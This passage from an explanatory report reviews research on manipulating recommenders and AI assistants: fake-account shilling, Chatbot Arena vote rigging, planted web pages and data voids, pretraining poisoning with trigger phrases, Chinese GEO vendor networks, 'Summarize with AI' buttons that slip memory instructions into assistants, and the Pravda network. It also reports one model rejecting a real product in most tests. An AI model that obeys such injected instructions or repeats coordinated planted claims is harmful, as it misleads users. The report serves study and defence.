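| Gu and colleagues, books | 3,441 | About 170 | Not reported | Top 10 of 18.9% of users |
| Nguyen and colleagues, films | 943 | Not reported | Top 10 of 0.18% | Top 10 of 4.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, beauty products | 40,226 | About 800 | Top 10 of 0.01% | Top 10 of 0.04% |
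| Guan and colleagues, clothing | 39,387 | About 39 | Top 20 of 0% | Top 20 of 72% |

These results aren't directly comparable, since the lists differ in length and some teams chose much less popular targets than others. Still, the number of accounts is a poor predictor of the damage. Zhao's attack used about twenty times as many accounts as Guan's and had almost no effect in absolute terms. When a recommender relies on an item's text and images, a few well-chosen edits to them may matter more than hundreds of fake purchases.

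### When the user is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents run their social media accounts, which gives manipulators another way in. An agent that likes posts also trains its own feed. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated a platform that scores each post as follows:

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The manipulator publishes a chain of posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the user's profile, and each later stage matches it a little less. Once the agent has liked some posts from one stage, the second part of the formula ranks posts from the next stage high enough for the agent to see them.

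For example, suppose the last ordinary post selected has a profile similarity of 0.80 and a final-stage post has 0.68. Before the agent has liked anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. After the agent has liked five fourth-stage posts, the final-stage post might have a similarity of 0.95 to those posts and the ordinary one 0.60. The final-stage post then scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and outranks the ordinary one, which scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

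The manipulator can't use the chain to introduce just any subject. Under simplifying assumptions, Xing and colleagues show that with a cut-off of c, posts with a profile similarity below c / (2 − c²) lose to ordinary posts. For a cut-off of 0.80, this limit is about 0.59.

The researchers mixed 200 planted posts with 2,000 ordinary ones. For each of 50 user profiles, they ran 400 rounds, each showing ten posts to a language model acting as the user. On average, final-stage posts first filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds, depending on which of six models was used. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, also ended up with a large share of planted posts in its feed.

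The manipulator in this experiment needed no fake likes and published everything in advance, so in principle a single account could have done it. But the conditions were favourable. The manipulator knew the user's biography and planted about 9% of all posts, and the simulated platform ignored popularity and freshness, which many real feeds take into account.

### What simulations on public data leave out

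These results are hard to scale up to a live service. Fake accounts equal to 5% of real users would number about 170 in Gu's book data, but 5 million on a service with 100 million users. The experiments don't show whether a manipulator needs the same share of accounts or the same number. The number may matter more in a system that uses nearest neighbours, because the fakes only have to compete with genuine neighbours who have rated the target item. A large site has many such neighbours for a famous film but none for a new one.

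The datasets also leave out some of the easiest targets, because Gu's and Zhao's teams both removed items with fewer than five interactions. A public dataset may already contain fake ratings, which researchers count as genuine.

In most of these simulations, accounts are free and the recommender learns from every rating. A live platform may ask for a phone number or proof of purchase, give new accounts less influence, or discard suspicious ratings before training. Outsiders can seldom check these defenses because companies rarely publish data on attacks and detection, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a podcast summary. The playlist experiment by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner was more realistic because it used a model that Deezer had deployed, but it also had no live audience.

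Offline experiments don't capture how real people react to what they see. Gu and colleagues note that these experiments can't directly reproduce how a live service exposes items to users, so they approximated it by showing popular items more often. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards the prediction on the screen, even when the experimenters had falsified it. A successful attack could therefore lead honest users to add ratings that support it.

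### How people respond to a false vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a single false vote affected later voting on a live website where users voted comments on news stories up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one up-vote or down-vote when they were posted and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untreated comment. Comments given a false up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average.

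False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They made further down-votes more likely, but other readers responded with extra up-votes, which cancelled the damage. If shoppers behave the same way, static simulations may underestimate how much fake accounts can promote a product and overestimate how much they can demote one. But shoppers may well behave differently, because voting on a comment is quick and free, whereas most people review a product only after buying it.

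Because assignment was random, the experiment is strong evidence that the false votes caused the difference. It also shows that early votes on an item influence later ones, so a platform that deletes a false vote may still keep the honest votes that the false one attracted.

### Rigging a leaderboard of AI models

Thin data is not the only weakness. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, had collected well over a million votes when two teams studied it in 2025. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

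chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning 51.4% of the time, so close rivals are easy to reorder. For example, a hypothetical model that has won half of 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents would need about 300 false wins to raise its share to 51.4%. That would move it up roughly 10 points, possibly past several competitors.

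Hiding the models' names offers some protection, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*). In their offline simulation of the site without additional defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

A manipulator who votes only when the target model appears has to go through many contests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that with more than 190 models on the site, any given one appeared in only about 1% of new contests. At that rate, casting 300 useful votes would take about 30,000 contests.

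A much faster method is to cast false votes in matches between other models too. Because the site computes all the scores together, these votes can change the target's rank, for example by making the model just above it lose. In simulations that added false votes to about 1.7 million real ones, a few hundred were enough to move a model up the ranking.

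## Can planted web pages change what an AI assistant answers?

Planted pages can change an AI assistant's answer fairly easily when little else exists on the subject. In one experiment, eight of ten assistants cited articles about an invented scientific concept within a week of publication. Planted pages are much less effective where good sources already exist, and their success depends heavily on which language model writes the answer.

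### From question to answer

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks an assistant whether Ulvexa, a fictional supplement, is safe for children. The assistant's language model first rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as "Ulvexa side effects". A search engine retrieves matching pages, and ranking software picks those that look most relevant or credible. The model then writes its answer from their text. Some assistants search several times before they answer.

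A manipulator can't alter any of this machinery, but can publish a page for it to find. The page can drop out at each step, so its chance of reaching the answer is a product:

P(retrieved) × P(selected, if retrieved) × P(used, if selected)

If each of these three probabilities is 50%, the page reaches one answer in eight. For Ulvexa, the first two are probably close to 100% once the search engine has indexed the page, because no other page mentions the name.

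Guerra and colleagues distinguish three ways a page can appear in a response. The assistant may cite the page (repeat its content and link to it), use its content without a link, or only list the link. None of these means that the assistant recommends what the page promotes, since it may cite a page and add that no other source supports it. Most of the experiments below count citations, so they are better evidence about exposure than about persuasion.

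### Pages absorbed in training

A planted page can also end up in the text a company uses to train its model. The page could then influence answers for as long as the model is in use, even when the assistant doesn't search the web, and no citation would show where the information came from. But the manipulator has to wait for a new model and can't tell in advance whether the page will be included.

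Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack needs. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, although the documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The study did not show that 250 pages could make a model recommend a product or repeat a false claim. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, and did not test whether the effect would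 survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic notes that getting pages into the training data was already the main obstacle for attackers, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

The number may also be less constant than it looks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed.

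Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the obstacle that Anthropic mentions. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages:

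0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, a manipulator would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Automated commenting tools could plausibly do this, but Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, and some sites may block such tools.

The researchers also trained models on short texts that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. At the highest dose of these texts, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons before it was trained as an assistant, up from 52.5% without them. Assistant training reduced that increase from 19 percentage points to under 3. The smallest model kept about 7 of its 19 points, so the effect faded more in larger models, and commercial models are much larger still.

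The 250-document figure probably doesn't carry over to comments, because Souly's documents were around thirty times as long. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested on the 1.3-billion-parameter model equals roughly 10,000 typical comments, which would take attempts on nearly 8 million pages. A company that wants to promote a product this year would do better to get its pages into live search results.

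### Publishing where assistants already look

The most detailed study of live search is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the researchers put 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions to ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites, and Grok produced over a third of the citations.

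Some assistants rely on a small number of sites. The 20 most cited sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, but 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Reddit was the most cited site on Google AI and Grok, while YouTube was the most cited on Perplexity. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other assistants.

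On average, about eight of an assistant's ten most cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Most reviewed new posts within minutes or showed no delay. Reddit was harder, because new users need to build a reputation score before they can post freely and moderators often delete posts.

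A manipulator can therefore ask an assistant some questions, see which sites it cites and post there. To test this, the researchers invented two subjects: a split keyboard and the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. They also chose a subject that people already debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published an article on each subject on nine sites. They put made-up names and figures in each article so that they could recognise its content in an answer. They then questioned all ten assistants daily for a week.

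| Subject | Assistants that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages overstate the overall effect because they exclude assistants that never cited an article on that subject and count the others only from the day of their first citation. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

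The invented keyboard did much worse than the invented concept. One likely reason is that a question about which keyboard to buy also brings up real keyboards, whereas a question about the Cactus Gravity Protocol brings up nothing else. The subjects and questions differed in several ways, so Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after day 11, but Doubao and several others still cited them on some of the next four days.

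### Better sites or more posts?

Where a page appears seems to matter more than how many copies there are. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of similar articles with conflicting claims about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article in each pair on a site that assistants often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer. The researchers then added more posts on the other sites. It took at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a WordPress site they ran themselves produced no citation within a week. The gap is large, though the exact numbers depend on the destinations and sites they chose.

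Publishing more articles on a preferred site helped somewhat. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented subjects on Sohu, a Chinese media site. The subject with one article received 24 citations, and the subject with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. However, each number of articles was tested on a different subject, and some subjects may have been easier to promote.

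To check that the Cactus Gravity Protocol result wasn't a fluke, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a TV show and a theme park. They published three posts about each on the sites that had worked best before. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the assistants misread its name and searched for something else. One appearance in 210 answers per subject is a low bar, but the overall rates were also high, with 32.4% of the 2,100 answers citing a post and 28.8% containing a marker. The typical subject reached about half of the assistants, and DeepSeek did not cite posts about any of the ten.

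The researchers also paid a company $14 to promote an invented microscopy technique. Within 28 minutes the company had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, four of which assistants often cite. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. A single purchase can't show how often such services work (the next section covers the companies that sell them).

### Data voids

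Guerra and colleagues studied data voids directly, and asked which kinds are easiest to exploit. They created 56 voids of five types:

- Breaking news: a false claim about a recent event, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always red.
- New terms: a phrase nobody had used before, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones".
- Outdated terms: an old expression with a new meaning.
- Renamed concepts: an unfamiliar name for something well known, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication.
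- Loaded questions: a question that assumes a conspiracy, such as why governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

The researchers published one page for each void. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 responses.

The planted page appeared in 31% of responses. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56% of responses, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they did not submit never appeared, although 25 days may have been too short for search engines to find them. Like Liu's WordPress result, this suggests that getting a page into the search results is harder than writing it.

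Questions about breaking news were the easiest to exploit and loaded questions were the hardest, perhaps because conspiratorial wording makes the models more cautious. Adding statistics, citations and an early summary to a page, as marketers recommend for getting cited by AI, made no detectable difference. Only ten pages lacked these features, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

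Asking sceptical questions gave users little protection. The planted page appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 34% of responses to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Scepticism had a clearer effect on warnings. When the assistant cited or used the page, it expressed some doubt in 41% of responses to sceptical questions, compared with 16% for neutral ones. Across all question types, about 73% of responses that cited or used the page carried no warning, even though the claim rested on that page alone.

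The experiment assumes that somebody has already persuaded the user to ask about the subject, but few people would ask about algorithmic sanctuary zones unprompted. A manipulator who uses an invented term therefore also has to spread it, for instance on a parents' forum. Spreading the term can also make the planted page more likely to appear, because questions containing more of the page's own vocabulary brought it up in 39% of responses, compared with 31% for plain neutral questions.

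Data voids also matter outside experiments. An observational study by Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, concluded that chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites because of gaps in the available information rather than because propaganda had flooded the web.

### When real sources compete

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested something closer to persuasion. They asked a model 44 ordinary questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For the model's first search, they supplied ten stored Google results, with the top one or top three replaced by planted pages. They counted an attack as successful only if the model recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

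Success averaged 13.4% but varied widely between the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the ranking is probably out of date, but it shows that two assistants can read the same pages and give very different advice.

Success also depended on the type of attack. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked. A single page made to look like it came from an authoritative institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average, and three seemingly independent pages that made the same claim succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective attack combined an official-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both, and succeeded in 37.2% of cases.

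The success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one apparently independent source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or changing the position of the planted pages in the list made little difference. The models seem to treat agreement between websites as evidence, much as a recommender treats agreement between accounts, even though one person can write all the websites.

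When the chain of three linked pages failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably towards the planted claim in 15% of cases.

Chen and colleagues put the planted pages into the search results themselves, so these figures measure only how often an assistant recommends the product once the pages are there. Getting pages into the results is difficult when many other pages already cover the question. If a manipulator succeeded one time in twenty, even Gemini 3 Flash would recommend the product in only about 1.6% of answers (0.05 × 31.4%).

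Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated that earlier step. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten real web pages and gradually added 20 pages written by a language model. They compared rankings from a standard keyword-matching formula with rankings from a language model that judges relevance.

In the first simulation, the added pages were competent machine-written rewrites of the real ones, like the output of a content farm. When they made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten places under both methods. The answers stayed around 68% to 70% accurate, so a user would not have noticed that most of the evidence came from machine-written pages.

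In the second, the added pages contained plausible but false names and numbers. With the keyword formula, these pages took 19% of the top ten places when they made up 67% of the pool, and 24% when they made up half. With the language model, they took almost none. Even with the keyword formula, they received at most 0.5% of the citations, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about determined manipulators. A small, cheap model wrote the false pages without seeing the real ones, and each page contained its own errors. Chen's results suggest that several pages making the same false claim would be harder to resist. The test also used models from the same family to write the pages, rank them, answer the questions and judge the answers.

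### What an invented subject can show

Researchers use invented subjects mainly because this makes the source of an assistant's answer clear. If an assistant describes the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the information must have come from the planted articles. Using harmless inventions also avoids misleading people about medicine or elections. These experiments show that an ordinary person can get text into an assistant's answers without special access, sometimes within a day.

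These results don't show that the same person could change what the assistant tells people about vaccines or the best-known laptops. An assistant asked about an invented concept has only the planted pages to go on, but on a familiar subject the planted pages have to rank above competing pages and then outweigh them in the answer. Liu's debate about programmers shows that planted articles can still get cited on a subject with plenty of coverage, but even after the first citation, only 3.5% of the answers repeated their claims. Nobody has run a controlled comparison that keeps the subject the same and varies only the amount of competing material. Guerra and colleagues say that such a comparison would be difficult, and that planting false claims about subjects such as vaccines would raise ethical problems.

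The results on invented subjects apply most directly to new or obscure ones, such as a start-up, a recently launched supplement, a small town's restaurants or an event from this morning. A few ratings or searches also have the most effect on these subjects, because there is so little other data about them. People often most need an assistant to search for such subjects, because the model won't have learned about them in training.

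An assistant could protect itself by distrusting anything with few independent sources, but it would then distrust real new products too, because the first page about a real product may look just like the first page about a fake one. Chen and colleagues saw models both accept fakes and reject a real product when they asked two models to recommend skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. With planted pages in the results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, although the same type of attack had succeeded only 2.3% of the time on ordinary consumer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every invented skill, but in a separate test with no planted pages, it also rejected OpenClaw, a real product, or its skills in eight of ten cases.

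## Who sells influence over AI answers, and does it work?

Marketing companies in China openly sell places in AI answers, and assistants cite the articles these companies publish. It is much less certain that the articles make an assistant more likely to recommend a client, because the largest study of the trade could not compare the same products with and without a campaign. Researchers disagree about how much a pro-Russian network has influenced AI answers by publishing propaganda on a huge scale.

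### What vendors promise

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV covered the trade in its annual consumer-rights programme. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* gives CCTV's account. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from an online shop and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote more than ten articles, including made-up customer feedback, and posted two through accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later, he asked an assistant about the Apollo-9. It described the invented features as real and called the wristband suitable for older users.

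That question was a data void. Over three days the insider published 11 articles, including eight "expert reviews" and two rankings, and then asked AI assistants about health wristbands in general. Two assistants placed the Apollo-9 high on their lists. This result is more impressive because the Apollo-9 had to compete with real products, but CCTV did not report how many assistants he tried or how often.

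One vendor told CCTV that it had served over 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any assistant. It said it had to keep publishing because the assistants' algorithms changed every week. Another described building a chain of evidence that would hold up when a model cross-checked its sources, much as Chen and colleagues did with their linked pages. Li, whose company runs the Liqing system, said vendors could also smear a client's rivals. "Every business loves it," he said (translated by China Media Project, 2026). Three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), far more than the $14 that Liu and colleagues paid for a single job.

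The trade continued after the publicity. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that vendors had mostly changed their wording and now offered to make models' knowledge of a brand more accurate. Many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen because their margins are high.

To prove that they have delivered, vendors ask an assistant the same question before and after the campaign and show that the brand has appeared. This is a weak test. Suppose an assistant names a brand in 30% of its answers whether or not anyone promotes it. A vendor who asks once before the campaign and three times afterwards has a good chance of seeing the brand absent at first and present later:

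0.7 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 46%

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the sources behind Google's AI answers change more between two runs of the same query than Google's ordinary search results do.

### From two articles to 3,755 accounts

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what vendors do. The researchers, from UCLA and Georgia Tech, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. Two accounts published them, one on Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles, and one on the news site 360kuai. The researchers knew that these two accounts were paid, but only inferred that the others in the study were.

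They relied on the fact that a paid article has to name the client. The search went round in a loop:

1. A language model read the titles of an account's articles and picked out possible client names.
2. The researchers' software dropped names that ordinary writers often mention, such as famous brands.
3. It searched the publishing sites for the remaining names and noted every account that used one in a title.
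4. It accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The account might promote at least two clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
5. The accepted accounts supplied new titles for the first step.

Tang and colleagues' search found 8,525 accounts on Bilibili, of which they accepted 2,397. Accounts from 360kuai and Baijiahao, a self-publishing site owned by Baidu, brought the accepted total to 3,755. After excluding genuine news outlets, they analysed the 1,985 accounts whose articles they had collected. They estimate that they found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that this method could reach.

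To check the rule, an annotator who was not shown the signs of coordination read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts. On the 72 accounts that the annotator could label clearly, the rule's precision and recall were both 92.3%. But the annotator judged 65 of the 72 to be part of the network, so accepting every account would have given 90.3% precision. The rule accepted five of the seven organic accounts. The check therefore provides very little evidence about how many of the 3,755 accounts are organic.

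The accounts may not all belong to one business either. If a brand hires two vendors, a search for its name will lead from one vendor's accounts to the other's.

Tang and colleagues counted 466,357 paid promotional articles, which they call placements, but this number is also an inference. Only 11% name an identified client in the title, and software classified the rest from the wording of their titles or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the agreement statistic Tang and colleagues report implies about 77% agreement by chance alone.

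Almost all the placements for lesser-known brands promoted ordinary goods and services, including health products (17%) and financial services (14%). The network also advertised GEO vendors. It favoured ranked lists that answer a shopper's question, such as which liver-support tablets are best, and put the client first. These lists grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, mostly because new accounts joined.

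These accounts have very few followers. The median on Bilibili was 9, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets in the same search. The articles can still be worth paying for if search engines and AI assistants find them.

### Did the accounts post together by chance?

Accounts that post often will sometimes promote the same client in the same week by coincidence. To measure coordination, Tang and colleagues calculated the share of an account's active weeks in which another account also posted about the client. They then shifted each account's timeline by a random number of weeks, moving any weeks pushed past the end to the beginning. For example, a six-week shift in a ten-week period would move posts from weeks 1, 2 and 5 to weeks 7, 8 and 1. This preserves the pattern of each account's posts but removes any coordination in timing with other accounts.

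For the median client on Bilibili, the real overlap was 61.5%, against 29.4% with shifted timelines. The overlap was significantly above chance for 98 of 175 clients, when about nine would pass by luck. The test is partly circular because posting on the same day as others was one way for an account to enter the network. But the result held for 101 of 174 clients after the researchers removed accounts that had qualified only in that way. The evidence was weaker on Baijiahao, and on 360kuai no client passed once they corrected for the number of tests.

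Tang and colleagues found 363 pairs of accounts on different sites that shared at least five titles, and the typical copy appeared 32 minutes after the original. One Baijiahao account shared 16 of its 17 titles with the Bilibili account that had published the researchers' own order, usually within about half a minute. A product launch or a shopping festival could also make unconnected writers post in the same week, but it explains this copying poorly.

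### What the assistants cited

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network's articles targeted, such as road bikes and liver pills. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages that the assistants cited. They used three increasingly generous rules for deciding which of these came from the network:

| Rule | All assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | DeepSeek |
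|---|---|---|---|
| A known network account wrote the page | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Also count pages with a matching title or byline | 7.2% | 22% | 2% |
| Also count any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 5% |

The first figure is probably too low, because it misses copies on sites the researchers did not search. The last is too high, because it includes independent articles that mention the client. All three apply to questions chosen to match the network's articles, so the share for the average question is probably much smaller.

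Wenxin cited the network most, mainly through Baidu's own Baijiahao. DeepSeek cited it least, possibly because of how it grades sources. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek treats self-publishing accounts without news credentials as high-risk.

No comparable map of a vendor's network exists for Western sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. That figure doesn't show how many of those pages someone had paid for.

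### Do the clients get recommended?

Tang and colleagues used a second set of questions to see how often answers named the clients. They chose 14 clients with long campaigns and asked eight assistants for recommendations in each client's category, three times each. For comparison, they counted mentions of a leading non-client brand in the same category. The answers named the client in 52% of cases and the leading brand in 68%. With only 14 questions, the gap could be due to chance.

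Fairly obscure brands appeared about three-quarters as often as market leaders, but this association doesn't show that the articles had any effect. Testing that would require a comparison with similar brands that bought nothing, or with the same brands before their campaigns. The campaigns achieved almost nothing if such brands would have appeared in 50% of answers anyway, but were good value for money if that figure would have been 5%.

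In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. Again, one would expect this if the articles worked, but popular brands also tend to appear in more web pages and more answers.

Clients who published more were not named more often. Among the 14 clients, the correlation between the number of placements and the naming rate was slightly negative and not significant. A separate test of 40 other clients, spread across four levels of volume, found no correlation. Results depended heavily on the category. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food.

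Tang and colleagues could not tell what makes a category receptive, and the presence of a dominant rival did not explain it. Assistants may read only a few pages for each answer, so a hundredth article on a subject would add little beyond the tenth. Where articles are published may also matter more than how many there are, as Liu and colleagues found with travel destinations. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 relevant accounts on Baijiahao but 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Brands may also buy more articles when assistants ignore them, which would hide a real effect of volume.

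The best evidence of influence is an unusual phrase that two AI assistants repeated. The network published 1,185 placements for one bicycle brand, and many described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin gave this hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini also gave it. The assistants are unlikely to have produced the phrase independently, although the researchers could not establish which page it came from. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

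The network was less successful at hiding bad news. It published articles defending a stock-advice company, but 19 of 25 answers about whether the company was reliable still mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

These results may not apply to the newest assistants. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers could not test ByteDance's Doubao, which was the quickest to cite planted articles in Liu's experiments.

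### How the network changed after the broadcast

CCTV had used ranked lists as its main example. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of placements titled as rankings fell from 50% to 18% on the main Bilibili accounts. Other formats became more common, including titles phrased as a shopper's question, which rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

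The bicycle campaign kept posting rankings for longer, and they made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August. It switched abruptly in the first days of September, and 71 of that month's 80 placements took other forms. Many were presented as corrections, which warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading and then described the client's "real" standing. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new formats, 16 had posted rankings for the same client in August.

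The switch came just as a regulator published a bulletin criticising GEO marketing, but the timing doesn't prove that the bulletin caused it. Clients may have started to order something else. The accounts kept working together while the articles changed. A filter trained in the spring to reject top-ten lists would have missed most of the bicycle campaign by the autumn.

### Instructions hidden behind a button

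Some companies try to give the assistant instructions directly instead of using articles. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant saved this to its memory, it could favour the company in later conversations about something else.

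Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples in links people received by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft did not report how often the instructions worked. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that instructions hidden in web pages almost never worked. The buttons have an advantage over hidden text because the assistant receives the instruction as if the user had typed it. But each click affects only one person's assistant, and that person can usually view and delete its saved memories.

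### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had about 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network publishes mainly to influence AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

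NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested this in early 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025), NewsGuard asked about each of 15 false claims in three ways: neutrally, in words that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. Of the 450 answers, 48% debunked the claim and 18% gave no real response. The chatbots linked to Pravda articles in 56 answers, or about 12%.

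Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", though he never did. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether he had banned it, which makes it much easier for a chatbot to reject the false claim.

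The two teams also counted differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. About ten answers in the latter study cited Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might have counted those. Adding them would raise the 5% to at most 7.5%, so they can't account for most of the gap.

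Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids rather than grooming. They reason that if the network had groomed the models, citations should appear for all sorts of questions. The three questions on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. All 34 citations came from narrow questions, including one about whether a missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34, so the choice of search system also seems to matter a great deal.

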